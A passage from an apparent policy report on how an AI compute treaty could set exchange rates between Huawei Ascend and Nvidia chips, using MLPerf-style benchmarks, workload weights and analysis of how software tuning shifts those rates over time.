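| Unspecified mix | DeepSeek's Ascends and Nvidia's B series | 4 | Liang's reported remark |
| Frontier training | 910C or 950DT and GB300 | 8 to 10 | Modelled by Cunningham |
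| Unspecified inference | 910C and H100 | 1.7 | Press report of DeepSeek's tests |
| Training a small model | Ascend 910 (if a 910B3) and H100 | 3.5 to 3.8 | Measured by He and colleagues |

Suppose a treaty allowed one side 100,000 B300s and the other an equivalent number of 950DTs. For simplicity, take 3 to one as the true ratio for inference and 9 to one for frontier training. A single exchange rate would have these effects:

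| Exchange rate in the treaty | 950DTs allowed | Worth in inference | Worth in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, from inference | 300,000 | 100,000 B300s | 33,000 B300s |
| 6.75, from FP4 peaks | 675,000 | 225,000 B300s | 75,000 B300s |
| 9, from training | 900,000 | 300,000 B300s | 100,000 B300s |

No single exchange rate in the table gives parity in both training and inference. The inference rate would leave the Ascend side with a third of the other side's training capacity, while the training rate would give it three times the other side's inference capacity. The FP4 peak rate would give it more inference capacity but less training capacity than the other side. Separate rates for training and inference would give parity in principle, but owners can switch chips between the two, so inspectors would have to know what each chip was doing.

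If the treaty is mainly about dangerous training runs, its drafters might accept unequal inference capacity to get equal training capacity. But the inference gap would still matter for training, because chips that serve customers can also generate the answers used in post-training, and they could join a pretraining run if the treaty broke down.

An exchange rate for one workload would still apply to only one version of a chip. The 950PR and 950DT have the same compute die and peak FP4 performance, so they get the same peak-based score, but the 950PR has only 40% of the 950DT's memory bandwidth. According to the bandwidth calculation, it would take five 950PRs or two 950DTs to generate answers as fast as one B300.

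## Using reference workloads to set an exchange rate

Timing the same model on both chips would avoid most arguments about how to count operations. A treaty body would still have to choose the model, decide when a run is complete and check each side's code. Chip companies already compare chips this way in MLPerf, a set of standard training and inference tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Each test has a reference workload, a fixed model and task that every entrant must run. MLCommons aims to hold two rounds of training tests a year, and it published the latest, v6.1, on 16 November 2026.

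### How an MLPerf training test works

MLCommons first fixes a model, a dataset and a quality target. For a language model, the target is usually a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not trained on. One current test uses DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, with a target loss of 3.6 (MLCommons, 2026). Entrants load a saved copy of the model, train it until the loss falls to the target, and report how long that took.

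Tokens per second would be easier to measure, but Dell Technologies, which enters its servers in MLPerf, explains that throughput alone is easy to manipulate. A chip can process tokens faster with lower-precision numbers or larger batches, but the model then learns less from each token. If the benchmark measures the time to train a model to a set quality, an entrant who uses these shortcuts needs more tokens, which adds time.

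Two runs with identical settings rarely take the same time, because training involves random choices. MLPerf entrants therefore repeat each test, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest, as Kanter explains in a presentation. For v3.0, an earlier round, Dell lists three runs for the large language model, ten for speech recognition and 40 for medical image segmentation. A test that MLCommons added in 2026, based on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, needs ten runs for each configuration.

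Entrants choose between an open division, where they may train a different model from the reference, and a closed division, where their model must be mathematically equivalent to it. According to Kanter's slides, entrants in the closed division may vary the batch size, number format and padding, but not the number of layers or the random order of the data. The freedom over number formats would help in a comparison with the Ascend 910C, which lacks FP8. The 910C could run in a 16-bit format while an Nvidia chip ran in FP8, and both would have to reach the same loss.

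Entrants can also tune a few settings that control how the model learns. For GPT-OSS 20B these are the batch size, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the length of the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises. With tuning or luck, an entrant could reach the target on unusually little data, which would make the chip look faster than it is. To prevent this, MLCommons records how much data its own reference version needs, and a program checks every entry against these reference convergence points. An entry may not converge faster than the reference, and the *MLPerf Training* page describes how MLCommons normalises results that do.

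The reference depends on the hardware that produced it. MLCommons (2026) chose the GPT-OSS target of 3.34 after extensive trials on AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B200, where a run took about 6.5 hours in BF16. A treaty body would need to include Ascends in such trials, or it might not discover until the official test that a target was hard to reach with Huawei's software.

Under MLPerf's submission rules as of 2024, each entrant submits its code, logs and a system description, and the code must be sufficient for others to reproduce the result. Each entrant then reviews at least one other entry and has a week to file objections, citing the relevant lines of code. The owner can fix the problem or defend the entry. A committee of entrants and working-group chairs tries to reach consensus on any remaining objections, and the entrants vote if it can't. They may vote on objections to their own results,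 which the rules justify as a practical response to having competitors on the committee. The committee can waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2%. After publication, MLCommons can reopen a result if fixing it would reduce performance by more than 5%.

MLPerf's inference rules also forbid software that detects the benchmark and behaves differently in response. Entrants may not build any information about the test data into their programs. They learn the seed for the test's random numbers only a week before the deadline, and a result that others cannot replicate is invalid.

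### Who has taken part

Nvidia enters more of MLPerf than anyone else. Nvidia's *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that its platform was the only one with results on every training benchmark in v6.1. Google entered ten results, some on its own Ironwood chips and others on Nvidia's. AMD also took part in both 2026 rounds. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), AMD describes its June entry, on the MI350 series, as its most comprehensive so far. MLCommons' v6.0 announcement (2026) also names server and cloud companies, including Supermicro and Nebius.

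Huawei entered an early round with the first Ascend 910. TechInsights reports that it submitted only one workload, the image-classification network ResNet-50. A cluster of 512 Ascends trained the network 32% faster than a similar cluster of Nvidia V100s and achieved about 90% of the score of 512 A100s, which implies a rate of 1.11 Ascends per A100. The rate based on peak specifications was 1.22, since TechInsights puts that version of the Ascend at 256 TFLOPS and the A100 peaks at 312. In this test, Huawei's MindSpore framework used at least as large a share of its chip's peak as Nvidia's software did.

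The single workload was a favourable sample, since Huawei chose which test to enter and image networks like ResNet-50 use the chip differently from large language models. In Huawei's results outside MLPerf, one Ascend beat one V100 by 9% on ResNet-50 and by about 25% on BERT-base, a small language model.

No Ascend result seems to have appeared since. *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) lists the largest cluster for each type of accelerator in the November round, and the chips come from Nvidia, Google and AMD. Reports on the June round do not mention Ascend either, although they could have missed a small entry. MLPerf's rules would not exclude Huawei for selling mainly in China. A system counts as available if it has a price, at least one outside customer and a realistic delivery time, and the rules treat export restrictions as a normal condition of sale.

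Because entry is voluntary, even the companies that take part can avoid direct comparison. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) found that Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different systems, models and scenarios in that spring's inference round, so their results were only partly comparable. A treaty would have to require both sides to run every workload at the same sizes.

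### From training times to an exchange rate

A training time becomes an exchange rate when each side multiplies its time by the number of chips it used:

chip-minutes = number of chips × minutes to reach the target

exchange rate = chip-minutes on Ascend ÷ chip-minutes on Nvidia

No Ascend results have been published for the current workloads, but Google's Ironwood can illustrate the calculation. The times below come from the DeepSeek-V3 test in v6.1, as collected by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*.

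| Chip | Cluster size | Minutes to target | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 256 | 31.96 | 8,182 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,223 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,131 |
| Google Ironwood | 2,048 | 5.03 | 10,301 |
| Google Ironwood | 4,096 | 2.62 | 10,732 |
| Google Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,926 |

Comparing 2,048 Ironwoods with 1,024 GB300s gives an exchange rate of 1.25 Ironwoods per GB300, while comparing the largest clusters gives 0.99. Both rates come from the same model, target and round, but they differ by about a quarter because the two companies entered clusters of different sizes.

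### A treaty test, step by step

The two countries would first have to choose the workloads. In MLPerf, working groups begin about 28 weeks before the deadline and add at most two benchmarks per round. They send each proposal to an advisory board, which they try to fill with people from outside the competing companies, and settle disagreements by vote. Under a treaty, the United States and China would have one vote each, so they would often tie. MLPerf's committee breaks a tie by asking a chair who has no entry in the round, and as a last resort it uses a random number generator.

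A treaty could choose its reference models partly by lot. Each side would nominate, say, six open models and strike two from the other's list, and a public draw would select three of the remaining eight. The strikes matter because a country that would gain from slow results might nominate models that run badly on its own chips. The draw would have to come early enough for engineers to prepare. For comparison, MLPerf finishes its benchmark code 16 weeks before the submission deadline.

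Writing the code is harder to divide among the parties. In MLPerf, each company rewrites the benchmark for its own system and may borrow tuned settings from its rivals during the review, as Mattson (2020) describes. That works because every entrant wants a fast result. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that buys supercomputers, is stricter. Its *Benchmark Overview* requires bidders to produce the baseline result with the supplied code, changing only compiler options, libraries and how the work is divided. If the code cannot run on a proposed machine, the bidder may make limited changes to port and tune it.

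Running the code as supplied would favour Nvidia. LLNL's version of the MLPerf workload that trains Llama 3.1 405B uses Nvidia's NeMo framework and CUDA, so an Ascend could not run it without a port. A treaty body could ask for each chip to run both a plain port of the public code and a version that a joint team tunes within a fixed number of weeks. The difference would show how much the result depends on engineering effort. In He and colleagues' tests, new software lowered the rate by about a tenth.

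Each side should also be able to repeat the other's runs. AMD publishes instructions for rerunning its MLPerf v6.0 entry, with the dataset, the quality target and downloadable software. But MLPerf's main category allows only software that customers can obtain, and a treaty would also need to cover private software. A test that left out DeepSeek's unreleased cache manager, for example, could underestimate what the company's Ascend chips deliver.

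The test plan would set the cluster sizes before testing began. It could reasonably test both chips at the same three or four sizes, from a few hundred chips up to the largest cluster that both sides could spare. The treaty body would then calculate the exchange rate at each size. If the rates differed, it could use the one measured closest to the cluster size that developers use for the training runs the treaty limits.

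Averaging repeated runs would leave only a small random error. MLCommons reports a 1.5% variation between runs for DeepSeek-V3. Dropping the fastest and slowest of ten runs and averaging the other eight reduces the uncertainty to roughly 0.5% for each chip and 0.75% for the ratio between them, or about 3,400 chips in an allowance of 450,000 Ascends. MLPerf's tolerance for errors would matter more, because a 5% fault, the threshold for reopening a published result, would change the allowance by 22,500 chips.

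### How the weights change the allowance

Exchange rates differ between workloads even when one company makes both chips. CoreWeave, a cloud company, entered Nvidia's new Rubin chips and older GB200 systems in MLPerf v6.1. Rubin was 2.7 times as fast on DeepSeek-V3, using 256 chips, but 1.9 times as fast on Llama 3.1 8B, using 72. MLPerf publishes a result for each workload and no overall score. A treaty with a single exchange rate would have to combine those results, with a weight for each workload.

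Suppose a treaty body tests the Ascend 950DT against the B300 on three workloads and finds, in illustrative round numbers, that one B300 equals nine 950DTs in pretraining, 4.5 in post-training and three in serving users. One side proposes weighting pretraining more heavily because the treaty exists to limit dangerous training runs, while the other proposes weighting serving more heavily because most of the chips are used for that.

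| Workload | 950DTs per B300 | Pretraining emphasis | Serving emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9 | 60% | 20% |
| Post-training | 4.5 | 20% | 20% |
| Serving users | 3 | 20% | 60% |
| Combined exchange rate | | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| 950DTs allowed for 100,000 B300s | | 690,000 | 450,000 |

The first combined rate is 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.9. Changing the weights moves the allowance by 240,000 chips, about two months of Huawei's estimated production in 2026, even though the measurements stay the same. The side with Ascends would therefore argue for weights that emphasize pretraining, and the side with Nvidia chips for weights that emphasize serving, whatever they thought the treaty was for.

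The exchange rate also depends on which chip's time the weights describe. The calculation above treats them as shares of the B300s' time. If 60% of 100,000 B300s do pretraining, replacing them takes 60,000 × 9 = 540,000 Ascends, and the other two workloads are converted the same way. If the weights instead describe how the Ascends spend their time, an Ascend is worth 0.6 ÷ 9 + 0.2 ÷ 4.5 + 0.2 ÷ 3 = 0.178 of a B300, and the exchange rate is 5.6. The allowance then falls from 690,000 to 562,500 Ascends with the same measurements and percentages.

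A geometric mean, which raises each ratio to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, gives 6.3 whichever chip is the baseline. That settles the argument over the baseline, but the figure doesn't correspond to any particular mix of work. Using the B300's time shares is easier to defend if the treaty aims to let the Ascend side match what a given Nvidia fleet does. Either way, the treaty text would need the formula as well as the percentages.

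Negotiators might find it easier to agree on weights before seeing any test results. This advantage is limited, because both governments already know from public estimates that Ascends compare worst with Nvidia chips in pretraining. The weights could instead come from surveys of how each country uses its chips, but inspectors would have to verify the surveys, and the weights would shift whenever developers used their chips differently.

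### Models designed to suit one chip

The three rates in the example assume that a workload favors neither chip, but developers often design models around the hardware they have. For example, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Pangu Team, 2025) describes how Huawei's team set out to design a mixture-of-experts model of around 700 billion weights that would run well on the Ascend 910B. Training many candidates would have cost too much, so the team built a simulator that uses the chip's arithmetic speed, memory and network, and the way the work is divided, to predict how long a training step takes.

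The team checked the simulator against two real runs. The simulator predicted 3.03 seconds for a step that took 3.40 on 128 chips, and 15.49 seconds for one that took 17.20 on about 6,000 chips. Both predictions were about 10% too low, which the team thought acceptable for ranking models. The team then simulated about 10,000 configurations and compared the best eight.

The winning model had 61 layers and a width of 7,680. It trained nearly 15% faster than a 66-layer model of the same width. Reducing the width slowed training by 4% to 25%. The team attributes the advantage of wider layers to the 910B's high arithmetic power relative to its memory and network bandwidth, because wider layers give the arithmetic units more to do for each byte the chip moves. The ranking was different for inference. In one pair of models, increasing the number of experts from 240 to 256 cut inference throughput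 by 14.4%.

One of the eight has the same width, number of layers and number of experts as DeepSeek-V3, the model in MLPerf's test. It is narrower than the winner, so in Huawei's simulation it would run 4% to 25% less efficiently on the 910B. If Nvidia's chips handled both models equally well, an exchange rate of 4 on the DeepSeek-V3 shape could fall to between 3 and 3.8 on the winner's shape. The difference is simulated and applies to one Ascend generation, but the two models look very similar.

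DeepSeek-V3's design also reflects the hardware it was trained on. DeepSeek used H800s, which have slower links, and limited each token to experts on at most four servers to reduce traffic between servers. MLCommons requires entrants to keep that limit, so a chip with fast links between servers cannot take full advantage of them in this test.

Using several models from both countries would reduce these effects, as would accepting only models released before negotiations began. The treaty body could also generate its own models by choosing the width, depth and number of experts at random within agreed ranges. Nobody could then design a chip or a model around the test, but the random models might not resemble any that developers would want to train.

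Chinese developers who have only Ascends will build models for Ascends, as DeepSeek did with V4.1 Flash, and will get more from each chip than a neutral workload predicts. A test closer to MLPerf's open division could capture this. Each side would train whatever model it liked until it passed a common evaluation, and the treaty body would compare the chip-minutes used. But the result would also depend on the researchers' skill and what they had learned from earlier models, not only on the chips. The closed division's fixed model is therefore the better starting point for an exchange rate. The treaty body could also run Huawei's preferred model shapes to see how much the rate changes.

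### Workloads that go out of date

MLPerf replaces its workloads quickly. The 2024 rules list nine benchmarks for v4.0 of the training suite, including ResNet-50 and BERT. Nvidia's (2026) table of v6.0 results lists seven, only two of which were in v4.0: a recommendation model and the fine-tuning of Llama 2 70B. AMD, writing about v5.1, says Llama 3.1 8B replaced BERT because BERT had become obsolete. A treaty that had based its exchange rate on Huawei's ResNet-50 result would still be comparing chips by their speed at training an image classifier.

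Replacing a workload changes the exchange rate, even if no chip has changed. In the example with the pretraining emphasis, suppose a newer pretraining model gives a ratio of 7 instead of 9. The combined rate drops from 6.9 to 5.7, which cuts the allowance from 690,000 Ascends to 570,000. A country that had filled its quota would then be 120,000 chips over the limit. It would have good reason to block the change, and the veto in the MIRI draft could let it.

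Statisticians who compile price indices face a similar problem when old products disappear from shops. They price the old and new products in the same period and use the overlap to join the two series. A treaty body could likewise run the old and new workloads side by side for one round, so that both governments could see the size of the change before it took effect. It could also limit how far the rate may move in a year, for instance to 5%, and let owners meet any reduction by retiring old chips. The treaty would set the procedure and leave the list of workloads to a technical annex, and no single member should be able to block changes to that annex.

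Slow updates would also have a drawback. If the rate could change by at most 5% a year, moving it from 6.9 to 5.7 would take about four years, and by then the newer model would probably be obsolete too.

### Small tests and very large runs

Results from smaller clusters can be misleading about larger ones. The largest cluster that IT之家 lists for the DeepSeek-V3 test in v6.1 has 10,240 chips, while Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000. The chip-minutes in the DeepSeek-V3 test barely changed from 256 to 1,024 GB300s, which suggests almost perfect scaling (although Google entered the smaller cluster and Nvidia the larger), but they were 72% higher at 10,240. Google reported 96% efficiency in scaling up to 4,096 Ironwoods, but doubling that number made the run only 1.54 times as fast.

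The Ascend 910's speed advantage over the V100 also differed between Huawei's early tests. It was 9% when Huawei compared single chips on ResNet-50 and 32% in a cluster of 512. The software may have improved between the two tests, but no one could have predicted the cluster result from the single-chip one.

Part of the efficiency loss at 10,240 chips comes from the design of the test. MLPerf keeps the job the same size as chips are added, so each chip has less to do between exchanges of data. The largest run lasted 83 seconds. A developer with 10,000 chips would normally give them a much longer job, and could choose a model large enough to keep them busy. A treaty body could likewise use larger jobs for larger clusters, or set a lower training-loss target so that the run lasts for hours.

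A short test also misses failures. The 1,024 GB300s used about 5.7 chip-days to reach the target, while Beam's pretraining took about 135,000 chip-days on similar hardware. Beam's cluster had to recover from a failure about every five hours, so a run of a few minutes would usually finish without one. If Ascend clusters fail more often than Nvidia's, as the reports about DeepSeek's R2 suggest, a short test would overrate Ascend.

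A longer trial would capture losses from failures, but running 8,192 chips for three days takes about 24,600 chip-days, nearly a fifth of Beam's whole pretraining, and each side would have to take the chips out of service. The result would also depend on how well the operators manage the cluster, as Beam's goodput did. The treaty body could instead set the rate from uninterrupted runs and apply the same agreed allowance for failures to both chips. The rate would then not depend on the operators' skill, but it would ignore any real difference in reliability between the hardware.

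## How software changes the ratio on unchanged hardware

An exchange rate based on delivered throughput goes out of date whenever either side improves its software, because better software can raise a chip's MFU while its peak stays fixed. Teams that train large models on Ascends have reported gains ranging from 50% to threefold on a single model. If Ascend MFU rises by a third while Nvidia's stays the same, the correct number of Ascends per Nvidia chip falls by a quarter.

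### Where the gains come from

Tuning mostly means finding out why a chip's arithmetic units are idle and removing the cause, which can be inside a kernel. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute profiled one training step of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs. The kernel that took the most time, 17% of the total computing time, computes the backward pass of the model's sparse attention, in which each token looks only at selected earlier tokens. Its arithmetic circuits were busy for less than 10% of that time, and the rest was spent moving data and working out which data to fetch. Rearranging the data so that it arrives on time makes such a kernel faster on the same chip.

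The dimensions of a model's matrices also affect throughput. The Ascend's matrix unit multiplies blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, so Huawei's team made the dimensions in *Pangu Ultra MoE* multiples of 256. The matrices then still divide evenly into blocks after the software splits them among several chips.

Compilers can remove waste between kernels. The T-Rex profile recorded 206,503 kernel launches in one step. About 40,000 of these only converted numbers from one format to another, and these conversions took 6% of the computing time, nearly all of it spent loading and storing data. A compiler can fuse a conversion with the step before it, so the intermediate result stays in the chip's fastest memory. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), on models that China Telecom trained on Ascends with Huawei's help, reports that fusing a matrix multiplication with the reshaping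 and conversion that follow it produced a combined kernel that ran about 85% faster.

Communication between chips took about half the device time in the T-Rex profile. Software can reduce the delay by running much of this communication while the chip computes. For example, before a chip can send tokens to their experts, it has to learn how many tokens each expert will receive. The T-Rex team used this wait to run the shared expert, a group of weights that processes every token and doesn't need the count. Huawei's Pangu team says it overlapped 95% of its communication with computation. The team also gave each pipeline stage two separate groups of layers instead of one, which cut the pipeline's idle share from 19.0% to 10.5%.

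Better memory management saves arithmetic indirectly. When a chip runs short of memory, it has to recalculate more intermediate results, or engineers have to split the model into more pieces, which adds communication. The Pangu team recalculated only the results that took little computation to reproduce, and moved some of the more compute-intensive ones to the server's main memory until the backward pass needed them. The T-Rex team also used main memory to hold the optimizer's running statistics, which guide each weight update. Its software fetches the next portion while the chip updates the current one, so the transfers add little time.

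Some of the largest gains come from changing system settings rather than the model's code. These changes leave the chip's published peak the same. Ascends have a power-saving mode that lowers the clock when kernels are very short. Mixture-of-experts training uses many short kernels, so Liu and colleagues found their chips slowing down mid-run. Changing a threshold in the firmware, the software built into the chip, raised throughput by 25 to 30% on 4,096 chips. Reserving processor cores for the training program added 10 to 15% on large clusters, and changing how the servers handle memory requests added 3 to 5%.

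Faster recovery from failures raises throughput over a whole run but does not change MFU during steady running. Engineers can save the model more often, so that a crash wastes fewer steps, or restart faster. MFU measured between crashes would not reflect the fixes that raised goodput in Beam's pretraining by a quarter.

### Reported gains on Ascend

The Pangu team trained its 718-billion-weight model at an MFU of 18.9% on about 4,000 chips before tuning and 30.0% on about 6,000 afterwards. The paper divides the improvement among four groups of changes. The last column follows from the paper's cumulative figures:

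| Change | Cumulative gain in MFU | Gain from this change |
|---|---|---|
| Selective recalculation and swapping to main memory | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Overlap of communication and computation | 28.6% | 11.1% |
| Fewer waits for the server's processor | 49.2% | 16.0% |
| Fused kernels | 58.7% | 6.4% |

The gain credited to each change depends partly on the order in which the team added them. The paper's text says the baseline ran on 4,000 chips, but the table's caption says every step ran on 6,000. If the baseline ran on 4,000 chips, the software's true effect was probably a little larger than 59%, because MFU tends to fall as clusters grow.

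Token throughput supports the size of the gain. It rose from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens a second in total, and from about 150 to 240 per chip. The per-chip gain, a factor of 1.6, doesn't depend on how operations are counted. The 30% figure is less certain. At six operations for each of the 39 billion weights a token uses, 240 tokens a second is 57 TFLOPS, or 14 to 20% of a 910B's peak, depending on the version. Huawei's operation count presumably includes a large attention term.

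The T-Rex team started from an open-source recipe for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, and raised MFU from 11.67% to 34.22%, a factor of 2.93. The work was post-training, but it ran forward and backward passes over text and adjusted all the weights, so it used the chips much as pretraining does. The team changed how it divided the model among chips, coordinated the chips better with the servers' processors, and rewrote kernels with the help of an AI agent, AuraKernel. The agent calculates a promising way to cut the data into pieces, then repeatedly edits the kernel, checks that its output is still correct, times it, and keeps the changes that help.

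Both teams measured their own work, and Huawei sells the chips on which Pangu ran. No outside laboratory has published a repeat of either test. The factor of 2.93 reflects the low starting point as much as the result, since 34% is not far above what Huawei had reported for Pangu a year earlier. But a treaty body that ran the public recipe without tuning it might have measured that same starting point. In the running example, the treaty would allow about 477,000 Ascends for 100,000 H100s at an MFU of 11.67%, and about 163,000 at 34.22%.

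Liu and colleagues give gains from separate changes to TeleChat3 but no overall MFU. Besides the gains from firmware and server changes, they report about 10% from better pipeline scheduling and about 15% from sending expert traffic through fast links inside each server where possible. Multiplying all of these gains gives a factor of 1.8 to 2.0, but the team measured them in different tests, so they probably overlap and the real total may be lower.

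### DeepSeek's Ascend libraries

This kind of work spreads when developers publish it as libraries. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of tools it had already written for Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* describes DeepGEMM-Ascend, which handles matrix multiplication, and DeepEP-Ascend, which routes tokens to experts on other chips and combines the results. The release also extended TileLang, a language for writing kernels, to generate and schedule code for the Ascend 950 directly. Because DeepGEMM-Ascend uses the same programming interface as the Nvidia version, developers can move to Ascend without rewriting every call.

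DeepSeek says its matrix multiplication reached 99.8% of the 950DT's theoretical BF16 speed under some conditions (Mynavi News, *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ*, 2026). He and colleagues got 66 to 82% from Nvidia's library on the H100, though the matrices and test conditions differed. DeepSeek ran its benchmarks on a proof-of-concept kit that is not publicly available (TechRadar, *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools*).

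The two new libraries work only on the Ascend 950 series, so a country with only 910Bs and 910Cs would gain nothing from them, while one with 950DTs might gain a lot. If a treaty gave each chip a delivered rate, such a release would change some rates but not others. How much the 950DT's rate changed is unknown, because the operating figures that DeepSeek published in December cover only two hours and there is no earlier measurement to compare them with.

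### Gains on Nvidia chips

Nvidia's software improves too, which pushes the exchange rate the other way. In tests by He and colleagues, the AI agent's new training software made the Ascend 910 15% faster and the H100 5% faster, so the correct rate fell by 9%. If the agent had improved only the Ascend's software, the rate would have fallen by 13%.

Gains on Nvidia chips can be much larger when a model is new. Shan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4 Pro on the same types of chip from its release in late April 2026 until early June. On the B200, at 50 tokens a second for each user, throughput rose from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt of electricity supplied. They assign each B200 a fixed 2.17 kilowatts, including its share of the data centre's overhead, so software alone raised the chip's throughput from about 650 tokens a second to almost 1,100, or about 1.7 times, in six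 weeks. An exchange rate of three Ascends per B200 at release would have become five by early June if the Ascend's software had not improved.

Throughput on the B300 tripled in under a week. Much of the gain came from a new DeepGEMM kernel that processes all of a chip's experts in a single launch instead of one launch each. The engineers also spread the experts over four chips instead of eight. On the GB300, whose 72 chips share fast links, engineers raised throughput by spreading the experts over 16 chips instead of eight.

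AMD's MI355X improved by more than 100 times in 26 days, but it started from a version that gave each user only one or two tokens a second. AMD's engineers replaced generic fallback code with proper kernels and moved the experts from FP8 to FP4, which reduced the data the chip had to load. A ratio measured on the first day would have reflected the unfinished port and almost nothing about the chip.

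These are inference results, and DeepSeek-V4 introduced an unusual number of new features for engineers to support at once. A training framework that Nvidia has tuned for years, such as Megatron-LM, probably has less room for improvement on a familiar model.

### The drift in the running example

The running example assumed an MFU of 45% for the H100 and 30% for the Ascend 910C, which gave an allowance of 185,500 Ascends for 100,000 H100s. Suppose that Ascend MFU rises to 40% after signing:

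delivered throughput = 185,500 × 800 TFLOPS × 0.40 = 59.4 million TFLOPS

The cap was 44.5 million, so the Ascends now do a third more work than the cap was meant to allow. At the new MFU, 139,100 Ascends would have matched the H100s. The other 46,400, about three weeks of Huawei's estimated 2025 production, are surplus. A peak-based allowance would have stayed at 123,700 Ascends throughout.

The surplus shrinks if the H100s also improve. The table shows how much work the 185,500 Ascends do for each unit of work by the 100,000 H100s:

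| Ascend MFU | H100 MFU stays at 45% | H100 MFU rises to 50% | H100 MFU rises to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 35% | 1.17 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 40% | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| 45% | 1.50 | 1.35 | 1.23 |

Only relative gains in MFU affect the rate. A rise of ten percentage points is a gain of a third for the Ascend but only 22% for the H100, so the same rise moves the rate further when it goes to the chip with the lower MFU. To cancel the Ascend's rise to 40%, the H100 would have to reach 60%. In the top row, where only Nvidia's software improves, the H100's owner would be worse off if the treaty counted its chips by current throughput and made it retire some. If the rate were fixed at signing, the Ascend's owner would fall behind instead.

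### How fast the ratio could move

Huawei has claimed a change about as large as the one in the example in less than a month. Its May 2025 paper on Pangu Ultra MoE gave an MFU of 30%. Later, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, the company reported 41% for pretraining on a cluster of 10,000 chips. It credited better overlap, shorter waits for the server's processor, new memory management, a more even division of attention work, and faster kernels. If Nvidia's performance had not changed, a conversion rate based on the 30% figure would have left the Ascend's owner with 37% more throughput than the treaty counted.

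The announcement dates may make the software improvement look faster than it was. Huawei could have finished some of the work before it published the first figure, and the May paper already mentioned that more kernels and finer overlap were in development. The 41% is also Huawei's own figure, and the company has not published the operation count behind it.

The reported figures do not climb steadily over longer periods. The T-Rex team's recipe began at 11.67% in 2026, a year after Huawei's 41%, because DeepSeek-V4 used new forms of attention and other features that did not yet have fast Ascend kernels. Nvidia's chips went through the same cycle within weeks of the model's release. Throughput on a new model starts low, climbs quickly while engineers fix the worst bottlenecks, and then levels off. Two treaty tests a month apart could therefore give very different ratios early in this cycle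 but nearly the same ratio a year later. A treaty body would do better to test models that both sides have had time to tune.

Software may be taking less time to reach good throughput on a given chip. Liu and colleagues wrote a tool that chooses how to divide a model among chips, which cut tuning from about seven days to half a day. The resulting layout ran about as fast as the best manual design, with a step time of 39.97 seconds against 40.08. AI agents that write kernels could also shorten the work. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would open-source CANN's operators and other core Ascend software by the end of that year, which would let outside engineers fix problems that only Huawei's staff could reach before.

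### Whether the gains have a limit

Software cannot raise a chip's throughput above its peak performance. At an MFU of 100%, the 185,500 Ascends in the example would deliver 148.4 million TFLOPS, 3.3 times the cap, but no large training run comes near that MFU.

In the T-Rex profile, matrix multiplications and similar kernels took a third of the computing time, and communication took as long as computing. Making all of these kernels twice as fast would cut computing time by a sixth, a speedup of at most 1.2, and the speedup for the whole step would be smaller. DeepSeek's 99.8% therefore leaves almost no room to tune one kind of kernel further, but most of the step is spent on other work.

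Reported results suggest a practical ceiling well below the peak. China Telecom's cloud company, CTyun, reports an MFU of 44.2% for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, on 1,152 Ascend 910B2s. The figure is 47.1% if only the matrix units count towards the peak. Megatron-LM reached 48.7% on eight H100s with a much smaller dense model. An Ascend MFU of 40 or 45% is within what developers already claim, but 60% on a large run would be surprising. If Nvidia's software did not improve, the drift in the example would probably stop at around one and a half times the intended cap.

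Changing the number format can get around this ceiling, because each format has its own peak. If engineers learn to train a model in FP8 when it used to need BF16, an Ascend 950 can perform twice as many operations per second at the same MFU. The 910C can't gain this way because it doesn't support FP8. A treaty body would detect the gain by measuring tokens per second, but not by tracking MFU alone.

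### Whether one tuned model stands for others

Some improvements help almost any model. The firmware change in TeleChat3 would speed up any job with many short kernels, and reserving processor cores for training should help on most large clusters. A faster matrix library helps every model that uses the same formats and similar shapes.

Kernels written for one architecture carry over less well. AuraKernel's work on sparse attention would not help Llama 3.1 405B, which has no sparse attention. A kernel can fail to carry over even between models in the same family. Nvidia's own inference engine, TensorRT-LLM, contained a kernel with a fixed width of 4,096, which suited DeepSeek-V4 Flash but not V4 Pro, which has a width of 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that rejected V4 Pro, and for more than a week the default settings ran without crashing but produced invalid text, until Shan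 and colleagues wrote a fix.

A layout that works on one machine can also be wrong for another. DeepSeek trained an earlier model on H800s with a schedule called DualPipe, which overlaps expert traffic with computation by sending two batches through the pipeline in opposite directions. The T-Rex team rejected it because it keeps two portions of the model on each device, and their devices were already using 52 to 55 of their 64 gigabytes of memory. The team also had little to gain from overlapping expert traffic, which their machine's fast links held to 14.5% of communication time. For TeleChat3, that share was 30% until Liu and colleagues reduced it to 5%.

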